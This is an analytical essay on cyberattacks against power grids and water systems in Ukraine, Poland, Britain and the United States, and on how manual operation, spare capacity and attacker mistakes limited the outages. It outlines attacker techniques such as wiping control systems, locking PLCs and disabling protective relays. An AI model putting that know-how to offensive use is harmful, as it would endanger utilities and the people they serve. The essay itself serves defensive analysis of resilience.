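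Chile's electricity regulator charged both the coordinator and eight companies in August 2025, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*. It later fined Transelec, InterChile and Alfa Transmisora and sanctioned members of the coordinator's board, CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz* reported. Two more companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, were fined about 4.2 billion pesos each for not maintaining the backup installations for their SCADA systems, according to TVR's *corte de luz*.

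There is less dispute that testing could have revealed the weakness in advance. Chilean rules require companies to test SCADA every year under conditions like those of a blackout. The coordinator's preliminary compliance report, published less than a month before the failure, listed only one company as meeting the requirement, and it was not Transelec. Quanta Technology, a consultancy that audited Transelec at the coordinator's request, found that the required tests would have exposed the potential weakness in the control building's power supply, La Tercera reported. The lack of such testing is also the main reason to be careful with FERC's more reassuring finding, which rests on plans that most of the organisations had not tried out under blackout-like conditions.

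After the blackout, the coordinator ordered Transelec to be able to operate 13 key substations locally, with staff on site, within 30 minutes of any SCADA failure. The substations stretch from Tarapacá in the far north to Puerto Montt in the south, so few crews could cover two of them in that time. In the crew model, the order comes close to requiring one crew per site around the clock. With 12-hour shifts, that means at least two crews for each substation.

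## Attacks on electricity grids and how long they lasted

The crews in Chile had to cope with failed equipment and poor communications, but they didn't face an attacker trying to stop them, as crews may after a cyberattack. To test premise 1, that manual work has kept outages from cyberattacks short anyway, we need to ask what would have happened in each attack if crews had been unable to work manually.

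Eight attacks on electricity supply between 2015 and 2026 help to answer this:

| Attack | What stopped | Loss to customers | How service returned | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Substations of three distributors | About 225,000 customers, for up to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers on site | Months of manual operation |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | One transmission substation | About a fifth of the city's demand at that hour, for some 75 minutes | Engineers switched to manual mode | Unclear |
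| Ukraine, April 2022 | Nothing | None | No outage | Unclear |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Several substations | Reportedly 90 minutes to 2 hours | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | Remote control of at least 30 sites | None | Generation never stopped | No remote control, for an unclear period |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | Nothing | None | No outage | Security software blocked the attack |
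| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | Steam turbine and water treatment, briefly | None | Staff reset controllers and reloaded backups | One controller beyond repair |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator, reportedly for 4 days | No noticeable effect | Unclear | Unclear |

Customers lost power in only three of these attacks, all in Ukraine. The others show what can keep an attack from cutting off customers' power.

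### Western Ukraine, December 2015

Investigators have published the most about the attack on the three Ukrainian distributors. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, told its customers that intruders had disconnected 30 substations between 15:30 and 16:30, cutting off 80,000 of them. Everyone had power again by 18:56, according to the notices SANS collected. If the crews started only after the intruders had finished, they restored a substation every five minutes on average. Several crews must have been working at once, although closing a breaker at a large substation may also have restored smaller ones it feeds.

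SANS gives a range of three to six hours for the three companies together. If only the roughly 145,000 customers of the other two companies waited the full six hours, the attack caused at most about 1.14 million customer-hours of outage, a little below the 1.35 million used in the earlier bargaining example.

The attackers tried hard to prolong the outage. E-ISAC found that they erased workstations and servers, and ruined the devices that carried commands into the substations by loading faulty firmware onto them. They also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. At about 18:00 one control centre lost its backup power and could not restart its computers (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). According to CISA, the American team that interviewed the companies' staff concluded that the attackers wanted to interfere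 with the repair.

If technicians had been unable to close the breakers on site, the companies would have had to replace the ruined devices and rebuild their control-room computers before restoring power, which would probably have taken at least days. Sobczak and Behr write that the companies actually spent months in manual mode. That is an upper limit on how long the outage would have lasted without manual work, because a company whose customers had no power would have taken more risks to reconnect its systems sooner. Crews restored power in hours, while restoring normal control took months, and this contrast is the clearest measure from any attack of what manual work can achieve.

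### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, attackers moved from the distribution networks to the transmission grid. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, the field controllers at Pivnichna, a 330-kilovolt substation outside Kyiv, went offline. Power was back by 01:05, 72 minutes later, according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). The lost supply was about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that time of night, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack*.

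The acting head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, said its engineers quickly switched to manual mode and started restoring power within 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*). Full restoration took an hour and 15 minutes, according to ITPro's *Researchers confirm that Ukraine outage was cyber attack* (2016), which is close to C4ISRNET's figure.

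The engineers had a much easier task than the crews in 2015. They had only one substation to restore, and the attackers had switched off its field controllers without destroying them. Investigators told C4ISRNET that this made restoration easier. Manual work ended the outage, but Ukrenergo might have been able to restart the controllers and close the breakers remotely instead. That would probably have taken longer than 72 minutes, though perhaps not days.

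The method used in the 2016 attack was more worrying than the outage. In 2015 several people had operated the breakers by remote control, much as a dispatcher would. In 2016 malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE sent the commands, with less need for human direction. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to target a power grid, and calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done. Software that can open breakers at one substation may be able to do so at hundreds, and in the crew model the number of sites largely determines how long restoration takes.

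### Ukraine in 2022

CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022* (2025) reports that attackers used a newer version of this malware in April 2022 to try to black out part of Ukraine. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency said they failed to cut the power, according to Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*. Because there was no outage, the attempt did not test manual restoration.

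Six months later, Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, succeeded in cutting power. On 10 October 2022 it probably used a utility's own SCADA software to open breakers at substations, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). This investigation by the security company Mandiant also found that the group may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months. The power failed on the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the city where the utility was located.

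Mandiant's report does not give the length of the outage. Tomlinson, who interviewed Chris Sistrunk, who co-wrote it, puts it at about 90 minutes to two hours. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers disrupted Ukrainian electrical grid last year* (2023) reports only that the outage lasted less than a day, which it attributes to Mandiant. Tomlinson's figure is plausible because Sistrunk said the outage was brief, but it comes from a single news report.

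It is also unclear how power was restored. Sistrunk said that the Ukrainians had restored it, but did not explain how. Sandworm erased data on the utility's office computers two days after causing the outage, but Proska and colleagues found that this did not affect the SCADA system. Dispatchers may therefore have been able to close the breakers from the control room, or crews may have closed them by hand, as in 2015. Until someone publishes an account of the restoration, this outage is weak evidence for premise 1.

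Manual fallback has worked against hackers partly because they left the heavy electrical equipment intact. A breaker that an intruder has opened still works, and someone only has to close it. A missile can destroy the breaker and the transformer next to it, and a crew then needs replacements before it can restore power. Sistrunk told Tomlinson that rockets and bombs had damaged substation equipment that could not return to service right away.

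### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

The attackers disabled field controllers at the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid. At least 30 farms lost contact with the distribution companies that supervise them, and the companies could no longer operate the sites remotely. The farms kept producing power because their generating equipment did not need the lost connection. The substations are usually unmanned, so they did not depend on anyone running the farms by hand.

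Manual work probably mattered more for restoring remote control. Some of the damaged controllers kept restarting and others had lost all their files, so technicians probably had to visit the sites to repair or replace them. A long delay might have caused problems if a distributor had needed to disconnect a farm, but it would not have cut off customers' power as long as the farms and the rest of the grid ran normally.

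The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers had been inside its network for a long time before they tried to destroy its data. CERT Polska found suspicious activity going back to March 2025, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible for all of it. Security software blocked the destructive program, so the plant had no outage.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 that morning. According to plant staff, the attackers stopped the PLCs and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down.

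At about 7:30, staff began to recover the controllers by returning them to their factory settings, which removed the attackers' password, and reloading backup copies of the control programs. The attackers were still in the network and stayed until about 10:10. Staff did not know this, and at first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by the engineers of contractors who were doing maintenance at the time.

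CERT Polska says the outage at the plant was short because the operators responded quickly, and that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. It does not describe a second shutdown, although the attackers were still inside the plant's systems after the recovery began. The attackers may have been content with one shutdown, or they may not have noticed the repair in time. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, which makes it harder to tell.

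This was manual fallback in the broad sense, because people on site restarted the equipment after losing automatic control. They restored the automation rather than running the turbine by hand, and to do that they needed clean backups, access to the controllers and the knowledge to reload them. A much more automated plant could recover in the same way if it kept all three. Premise 2, that automation removes the ability to recover, is therefore less convincing for this kind of restoration than for one that relies on a technician closing a breaker.

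### Britain, July 2026

The longest reported shutdown caused the least trouble for customers. Unnamed sources told the Telegraph that a British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026 and that they suspected Iranian hackers, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Michael Shanks, the British energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. The incident had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply.

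Four days (96 hours) is longer than the roughly 89 hours at which conceding became the better choice in the earlier bargaining example, but that example assumed 225,000 customers without power. Here the loss fell mainly on the plant's owner, who lost four days of sales and had to pay for the repair. An attacker could perhaps use such a threat to extort money from the owner, but would have little leverage over the government.

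The case also shows that a plant can take much longer to recover than the Ukrainian networks did. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that four days might be quick, depending on the scale of the attack. Without knowing what the attackers did, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the staff were unable to run the plant by hand. They might have been able to, but kept it shut while investigators examined it, since the country did not urgently need its power.

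### Whether the attackers held back

The outages might have been short because the attackers wanted only short ones. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, told Sobczak and Behr that the 2015 attack looked like a warning shot or a field test, and that attackers who wanted to do harm would have chosen completely different targets. Other observers suggested that Russia was retaliating for blackouts in Crimea, which it had annexed the year before but still depended on Ukraine's transmission grid. Either motive would require a noticeable outage, but not necessarily a long one.

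The choice of day fits this explanation too. Temperatures in much of Ukraine rose above 10°C, compared with a December average of about −2°C in Kyiv, so the outage was less likely to endanger lives. Two of the three areas were mostly rural, and people in all three were used to power cuts. But the attackers also tried to obstruct the repair, which seems unlikely if they wanted a short outage. They could have sent a warning just by opening the breakers. Restraint may explain why they picked those companies and that day, but it doesn't explain well why the power came back within six hours.

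Restraint is a more plausible explanation for the brief outage in Kyiv in 2016. The attackers hit one substation shortly before midnight, and some of the researchers investigating the attack thought it was "training", C4ISRNET reported. But Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, later analysed the malware and concluded that the attackers had hoped for more widespread outages and physical damage, according to SecurityWeek.

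Sandworm may have been in a hurry when it attacked in October 2022. Proska and colleagues note that the 2015 and 2016 attacks each included several ways of disrupting the control system, whereas the 2022 attacks included few. They think this probably reflects the faster pace of operations in wartime. Sandworm may have prepared its attack on the SCADA system in as little as two months, and its tools may have been ready three weeks before it used them. It may have been waiting for a particular moment, although Mandiant did not have enough evidence to say whether the group had coordinated with the missile strikes. If it had, it might not have needed the blackout to last longer than two hours.

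The Polish attacks are the hardest to explain as restraint. The attackers destroyed equipment in freezing weather and changed passwords and network addresses to slow the repair. Yet they did not stop generation, although CERT Polska says their access to the wind and solar farms was enough to risk disrupting it. They may have chosen not to, or they may not have known how, and the damage would look the same either way.

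### Mistakes by the attackers

Several of the attacks went wrong in ways that helped the defenders. In Kyiv, according to Dragos, the attackers tried and failed to disable protective relays. Dragos suspects that they wanted to damage equipment during restoration. If the attempt had worked, the power might have been off for much longer. In October 2022, Sandworm's data-erasing program reached the office computers but not the SCADA system. The group had been removing its traces from the SCADA system, and erasing that system would have removed more, so Proska and colleagues suggest that different parts of the team may not have coordinated properly.

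The attackers in Poland seem to have relied on partly automated tools. When the tools failed to damage one device at a wind or solar farm, they did not move on to the remaining devices in that part of the network. At the smaller heat and power plant, the attackers tried and failed to connect to some of the motor drives. CERT Polska found that this was most likely because they had not surveyed the network well enough.

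Few such mistakes are visible in the 2015 attack. E-ISAC was highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, since the faulty firmware worked at several sites within a short time. The attackers also had to learn three different control systems, one for each company. The crews' success in restoring power is more impressive because the attack had largely gone to plan.

The Kyiv outage was much shorter than the one in 2015, but it is less reassuring to defenders, since a fault in the attack may be much of the reason it was short. Attackers can correct a fault before their next attempt, so the length of this outage may be a poor guide to how long the next will last. A utility's manual controls and trained crews, by contrast, are still there when the attackers return.

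### Small targets and power from elsewhere

An attack on a small target can be less serious because crews have fewer sites to visit and the rest of the grid can more easily make up for whatever has stopped. Whether the grid can make up for it depends on what the attackers hit. If a generator shuts down, other power stations can produce more and customers may not notice. But if someone opens the breaker between a town and the grid, spare generation elsewhere helps only if another line can carry power to the town.

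Spare capacity was probably the main reason the British shutdown had no noticeable effect, since a large grid can easily replace one small generator. It would also have limited the damage in Poland, where CERT Polska reports that, under the conditions at the time, the system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. That margin could be smaller when demand is higher or a large power station is already out of service.

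It could also shrink if attackers hit more sites. Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai warned in Help Net Security that the next attack might hit several small operators at once. The attack on the smaller Polish plant shows one way this might happen. The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with both. The network allowed any device on it to connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this setup was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere, so attackers may be able to hit thirty small sites together as if they were one large one.

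A live transmission grid helped crews restore power in western Ukraine in 2015. E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low because it affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers for a few hours. For the companies, though, the attack was not small, and their crews had dozens of substations to restore. Sobczak and Behr report that hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators, which reduced the harm from each hour without power but did not shorten the outage.

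### Where manual work was decisive

Manual work was clearly decisive in restoring power in western Ukraine in 2015. The attackers had disconnected many substations, wrecked the operators' remote access to them and made few apparent mistakes, so the rival explanations account for little of the speed of the recovery. Recovery also required a live transmission grid, but customers would have stayed without power if nobody had been able to operate the breakers by hand.

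Manual work was partly decisive in two other attacks. In Kyiv in 2016, engineers ended the outage by hand, but they had only one substation to restore and its controllers were not destroyed. They probably saved hours, whereas the crews of 2015 may have saved days or weeks. At the smaller Polish plant, staff got the turbine running again, but it is less certain that they prevented an outage for customers, because the grid could have replaced the plant's electricity and hot water already in the pipes would probably have kept homes warm for a while. A shutdown lasting days in that weather would have been much more serious.

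Manual work cannot explain why customers kept their power in the other two Polish attacks or in April 2022, and its role in the October 2022 outage and the British shutdown is unknown. Premise 1 is well supported for the largest of the three blackouts and partly supported for the one in Kyiv. It is too broad as an explanation of why cyberattacks on electricity have done so little harm, because customers have also benefited from generators that run without a remote connection, from spare capacity and from attackers' mistakes. Adding automation to a distribution company would not necessarily remove any of these.

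All three blackouts also happened in Ukraine, and Tomlinson attributes them all to Russian hackers. Ukrainian customers and hospitals were already used to power cuts in 2015, and the companies' crews knew how to run their networks by hand. The three blackouts are therefore weak evidence of how long a blackout would last at a utility whose staff have rarely had to run the network by hand.

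## Manual running in plants, pipelines, heating and water systems

A technician who closes a breaker restores power at once, and the breaker stays closed after she leaves. After starting a pump by hand at a waterworks, however, someone has to watch the tank fill, stop the pump before the tank overflows, adjust the disinfectant when the flow changes, and restart the pump when the level drops. Factories, heating plants and pipelines present the same difficulty because they run continuous processes, in which a flow, pressure or temperature has to stay within limits for as long as the plant is working.

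In a water system, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) normally read the pressure, water chemistry and tank levels and operate the pumps and valves automatically, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026). An attacker can cut staff off from a controller that still works, or stop the controller as well. If staff have lost only the connection, they may just have to drive out and check on the equipment, but if the controller has stopped, they have to do its job themselves. News reports tend to call both situations "manual operation", although doing the controller's job takes far more people than checking on the equipment.

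### What manual running costs

Remote and automated operation lets the water treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). After an attack, the city might have to more than double the plant's staff at short notice.

In the earlier model of grid restoration, a crew visited each substation once. In a continuous process the visits repeat, so the number of crews depends on how often each site needs attention:

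crews on duty = sites × time per visit ÷ time between visits

Suppose a utility has 16 sites, each visit takes half an hour including the drive, and each site needs a check every four hours. The utility then needs two one-person crews on duty at all times. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so two crews require eight or nine employees. If each site needs a check every hour, the utility needs eight crews on duty and about 34 employees.

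At $50 per worker-hour, two crews cost $72,000 over 30 days and eight cost $288,000. These sums are tiny compared with the losses in the earlier bargaining example because customers still have water. An attacker who can only force a town into manual running therefore has little leverage. If paying a $100,000 ransom would end the attack, paying would cost less than refusing only if manual running would otherwise last more than 250 hours (just over ten days) with eight extra crews, or nearly six weeks with two. A larger ransom would rarely be worth paying.

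A factory has more to lose from manual running than a water utility does, because people working by hand may not keep up with the machines' usual output. If a factory that normally sells $2 million of goods a day runs at half speed for 30 days, it loses $30 million in sales, partly offset by what it saves on materials. A water utility only has to meet demand, and it can ask customers to use less.

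Manual running also reduces the margin for error. An automatic sensor can measure chlorine continuously, but a worker who takes a sample every hour may not notice a wrong dose for most of an hour. The risk probably grows as staff get tired, and it continues until the automation is back.

### The attacks on American water systems in July 2026

In late July 2026, attacks tested whether many American utilities could run manually. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, the state's technology agency told The Hacker News. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* puts the number at 36. The state's chief information security officer said officials detected the attack on the first day, a Sunday, and warned other towns with similar weaknesses.

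By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The attackers had reached PLCs over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the connected equipment, which in some cases stopped working. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. In a 30 July alert, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to "boil water notices and sustained manual operations". New Hampshire Bulletin later reported that at least 12 states were affected.

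CISA eventually counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in the water sector that month, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). The number of utilities may be smaller, because one utility can have many such systems. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, according to ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, so even 100 utilities would be fewer than one in a thousand. Still, Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, could not recall another time when so many targets had suffered operational effects at once, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

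Eight cases show how much the effects varied:

| Place | What failed | Effect on customers | Time without normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant, for up to two hours | Request to save water | At least a week |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Links to 2 water towers and 14 lift stations | None reported | About four days at most |
| Childersburg, Alabama | A controller in the SCADA system | None | Reportedly at least two weeks |
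| Woodbine, New Jersey | Telephone link to the water system | None | About two days at most |
| Cape May, New Jersey | Part of the computer network | None | Water controls kept working |
| Alpena Township, Michigan | Remote monitoring | None | Unclear |
| Brown City, Michigan | One well, for about two hours | Unclear | Unclear |
| Clayton County, Georgia (suspected attack) | A pumping station | Some areas lost water; boil-water notice | Unclear |

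These cases may not be typical. By the end of July, only four of the Minnesota cities had publicly described their experience, and the state was still working out how many of the 30 or more systems had been disrupted at all. Utilities that coped well may have been more willing to say so, although a loss of water supply would also be harder to conceal.

### Braham's two employees

On the morning of Monday 27 July, an operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700 residents, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working. The city announced at 9:34 that the plant was offline and just under two hours later that it was running again, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. ASIS reports that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. McLaughlin writes that they took manual control of the pump. Both accounts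 could be true if staff ran the pump by hand before reloading its controller.

The town's water tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, and staff finished the repair in two hours, so nobody's supply ran out. The city asked people to use less water while the plant was down.

The plant was still disconnected from the internet a week later. Mayor Nate George said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that two public works employees were running it on site and that nobody could adjust the treatment remotely. Two people working 40 hours each can cover less than half of the 168 hours in a week, so probably the controllers were working again and the employees were mainly making up for the lost remote connection.

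The tower may also have made the work easier. If the well can pump water three times as fast as the town uses it, eight hours of pumping a day is enough, and the tower supplies the town for the other 16. Two employees can split those 56 hours a week between them. Without a tower, the town would need somebody at the pump day and night.

Utilities do not appear to have published what manual running cost them in July. George said that hiring another employee or buying new security technology would strain Braham's budget, which depends heavily on state aid that has not risen with costs. The labour needed for manual running may be a bigger problem for a town that size than a national comparison of losses would suggest.

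### How long the utilities worked by hand

Water service generally recovered much sooner than the control systems. Braham's plant was running again within two hours, but its remote control was still down a week later. In Childersburg, customers never lost water. On 27 July, staff discovered an attack on a PLC, switched off the whole SCADA system and began working by hand. Antipov (2026) reported in *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века* that the system was still off two weeks later. He relied on earlier reporting by DysruptionHub, a news site that tracks cyberattacks, so the utility may have turned SCADA back on shortly before his article appeared.

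The Childersburg utility kept SCADA off partly as a precaution, while specialists improved its security. It expected this work to take about two weeks and could wait because manual operation was working. The Ukrainian distributors were in a similar position during their months of manual operation after the 2015 attack.

The other known recoveries were quicker. Plymouth disconnected its controllers from the cellular network, and crews ran the towers and lift stations by hand. The city had restored normal operation by about 30 July. In Woodbine, the attackers broke the telephone link to the water system, so staff restarted equipment by hand and ran it for a while without automation. Antipov reports that Woodbine and Cape May had dealt with their incidents by 29 July.

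DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the township lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems but never lost service. A count of customer outages would therefore leave out this attack, even though a burst pipe or failed pump might have taken longer to find while monitoring was down.

### When customers lose water

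Manual work did not prevent every interruption. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night. Parts of the county temporarily lost water, and the county briefly told people to boil their water. The county investigated the failure as a possible cyberattack, but its water authority told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that it was still waiting for a report on the cause (*Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*, 2026).

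Officials issue boil-water notices because pressure keeps contamination out of the pipes. If pressure drops, untreated groundwater may seep in. The FBI and EPA gave this warning about the July attacks. Restarting the pump restores pressure but does not show that the water is safe. Utilities usually test samples before they lift a notice, so customers may have to keep boiling water after the equipment is running again.

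Laboratory work is therefore part of a water utility's ability to restore service. After a mass layoff in early 2026, Central Alabama Water began sending out tests that it used to do in its own laboratory. An expert told WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, that this could delay the discovery of unsafe chemical levels, though probably not by weeks. Even if the utility had the switches and staff to run every pump by hand, it would be slower to confirm that its water was safe.

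*Cyberattack knocks water well offline in Brown City, Michigan* (Topping, 2026) reports that attackers used a cellular connection to change a network setting on the city's Well No. 3, which then produced no water for about two hours. The well's number suggests that the city may have had others to draw on. The stoppage was about as long as Braham's, which suggests that staff can recover quickly from this kind of attack if they notice it and can reach the equipment.

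### Why manual running works in some places

The FBI and EPA found that the harm from a compromised PLC depended partly on whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. If a PLC only monitors the level in a water tower, losing it does not stop the water, even if nobody on site knows how to run a pump by hand. Some utilities in the campaign may have avoided an outage for this reason, in which case they provide no evidence about manual fallback.

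Where a PLC controls a pump, staff need a way to run the pump without it. A switch that connects the pump's motor directly to its power supply will work even if an attacker has changed the PLC's password. If every command has to pass through the PLC, staff can do little until they reset or replace it. Childersburg's utility said the attack had not affected its manual systems, which is probably why it could switch off SCADA without interrupting the water supply.

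Stored water gives the staff time to get there. Service continues without a break if:

time to restart by hand < stored supply ÷ rate of use

Two days of storage was far more than Braham needed, and residents could have stretched it to four days by halving their use. Large networks may have much less time. Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 said that reservoirs in the South African province of Gauteng would empty "in hours, not days" if attackers shut down pumping stations, according to The Citizen's *Forget poisoned water, a cyberattack's real threat to SA is empty reservoirs*. The network serves more than 11 million people, and the highest areas would run dry first. Collard was describing a hypothetical attack, and her company sells security services, but the physical point is sound. If a crew needs six hours to restart a pump, a hilltop district with three hours of water will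 run out, even though a town with a full tower could wait.

Heating systems, such as the one supplied by the smaller Polish heat and power plant, similarly store heat in their pipes and in the buildings they serve. Operators have less time in very cold weather because buildings lose heat faster. Sewage works need empty space instead of a full tank, because when a lift station stops, wastewater collects in its chamber until it overflows. Plymouth's crews therefore had to reach 14 stations before the chambers filled.

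Small utilities may have the switches for manual operation but too few people to use them. Chris Hughes is one of only two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, according to McLaughlin. If one were ill during an attack, the other would have to run everything alone. Utilities can borrow staff from their neighbours after a storm or an equipment failure, but this is harder when an attack affects 30 towns in the same state on the same weekend. The FBI and EPA noted that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may let attackers use the same method on one customer after another. Those utilities might also all need the same contractor's help at once.

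Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he has kept remote technology out of his own wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. The system therefore doesn't depend on a remote connection, and his staff presumably get regular practice at running it on site. Utilities like Concord's do use remote technology, and others may follow because it saves on payroll.

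Staff working by hand also need readings they can trust. The expert WBHM interviewed described an engineer who sees normal numbers on every screen while an attacker is interfering with the plant. Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers in another campaign were falsifying displays and disabling alarms. Officials have not publicly linked the two campaigns. In July most of the known damage was easier to detect, because staff could see they had lost contact with a controller. But at least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs in its controllers at several sites. A pump running on an altered program might appear to work normally, so staff would have to check it against a gauge on the pipe or a sample from the tap.

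Finally, a company may stop equipment that still works. A factory may be unable to ship goods without its order system, and a pipeline company that cannot bill for fuel or confirm that its leak detection works may decide it is safer to shut down. A 2026 incident at South Africa's Rand Water affected its payment and mapping systems, but The Citizen reports that water treatment and quality control were not interrupted. In Cape May, too, attackers disrupted part of the utility's computer network while treatment and supply continued. Water utilities may find it easier than most businesses to keep operating in these conditions, because they can estimate household bills later and have a strong duty to maintain supply.

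### Who was responsible

Investigators suspected Iran from the start but had not confirmed this by early September. On 31 July, Turan (2026) reported that US officials thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible, and that the officials were also examining whether the attackers had disguised their identity. An anonymous expert later told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 5 September, New Hampshire Bulletin described the US government's attribution as tentative. Minnesota's technology agency had said in July that it could not yet tell whether one group had carried out all the attacks there.

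Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) cites press reports of 13 August that two groups linked to Iran, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, have claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. The claim is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it, and it came more than two weeks after the attacks, when their effects were already well known.

The attackers do not seem to have asked for anything. IBTimes UK reports that Minnesota officials received no ransom note, so the towns had nothing to concede. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran may have wanted to show the US government that it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and to weaken public trust during an unpopular war. If so, the attacks were a warning, though the known outages were probably too short to make it very frightening. But the attackers used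 only basic methods, such as trying passwords that utilities had never changed.

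## Ways an intrusion can defeat or outlast manual restoration

The American water utilities recovered quickly in July 2026 partly because the pumps still worked, staff could reach them, and Braham had a backup ready to load. An attacker could cause a longer outage by destroying repair crews' tools, breaking equipment that they cannot quickly replace, hitting more sites than they can visit, attacking again after each repair, or falsifying readings so that they do the wrong thing.

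### Destroying the tools of recovery

Attackers erased computers and ruined communication devices in western Ukraine in 2015, but crews restored power within hours. The malware that investigators connect with the Kyiv outage a year later had similar functions. According to E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), one part could erase configuration files and the software behind the operators' screens, which would cause confusion and delay recovery. Another could disable protective relays until someone visited the site and reset them.

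The erasing program waited one to two hours before it acted. The outage lasted about 75 minutes, so the program would have taken effect at roughly the time the power came back. It therefore probably threatened the return to normal control more than it threatened the restoration of power. E-ISAC was unsure that the attackers had used this malware at all. It rated the claim 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the malware on its systems. Dragos, which had confidential sources, treated the malware's use in the attack as confirmed.

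In Poland, the attackers reset three network switches and seven devices that connect industrial equipment to the network at the smaller heat and power plant, then gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses. CERT Polska inferred from the timing of the commands that the attackers had automated these steps. But the plant still had backups of its control programs, and staff reloaded them that morning. Without usable copies, they might have had to rebuild the programs with the supplier's help, which could have taken days or weeks.

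The time this route adds therefore depends on whether the equipment can run without its controller. A distribution company can close its breakers by hand and work without its control room for months, but a turbine that needs a working controller stays off until somebody repairs or replaces the controller. Keeping a clean copy of the program and a spare controller off the network would remove most of the attacker's advantage at little cost.

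### Damaging equipment that takes years to replace

Crews can close an open breaker in minutes, but they cannot repair a wrecked transformer on the spot. Wired's *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* (2020) describes the Aurora test of 2007, in which American researchers showed that commands alone can wreck heavy electrical equipment. The test involved only one generator, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could do the same at many working power stations, each with its own protection.

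The 2016 Kyiv attack may have been an attempt to cause this kind of damage on a live grid. The attackers first opened breakers to cause an outage, then tried to disable protective relays. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports Joe Slowik's argument that if operators had restored power with the relays disabled, a surge could have kept flowing and damaged the transmission equipment. Dragos describes the outage as only the first step towards this final phase.

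If Slowik is right, the attackers were counting on a quick manual restoration to cause the damage. He estimated that the outage might then have lasted "months or longer". The attempt failed because of errors in the code. Slowik also accepted that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the code had worked. E-ISAC had noted in 2017 that it was unclear from the published analyses whether relays of the targeted type were installed at the substation or within the attackers' reach. The sequence of steps is reasonable evidence of what the attackers wanted, but not of whether they could have achieved it.

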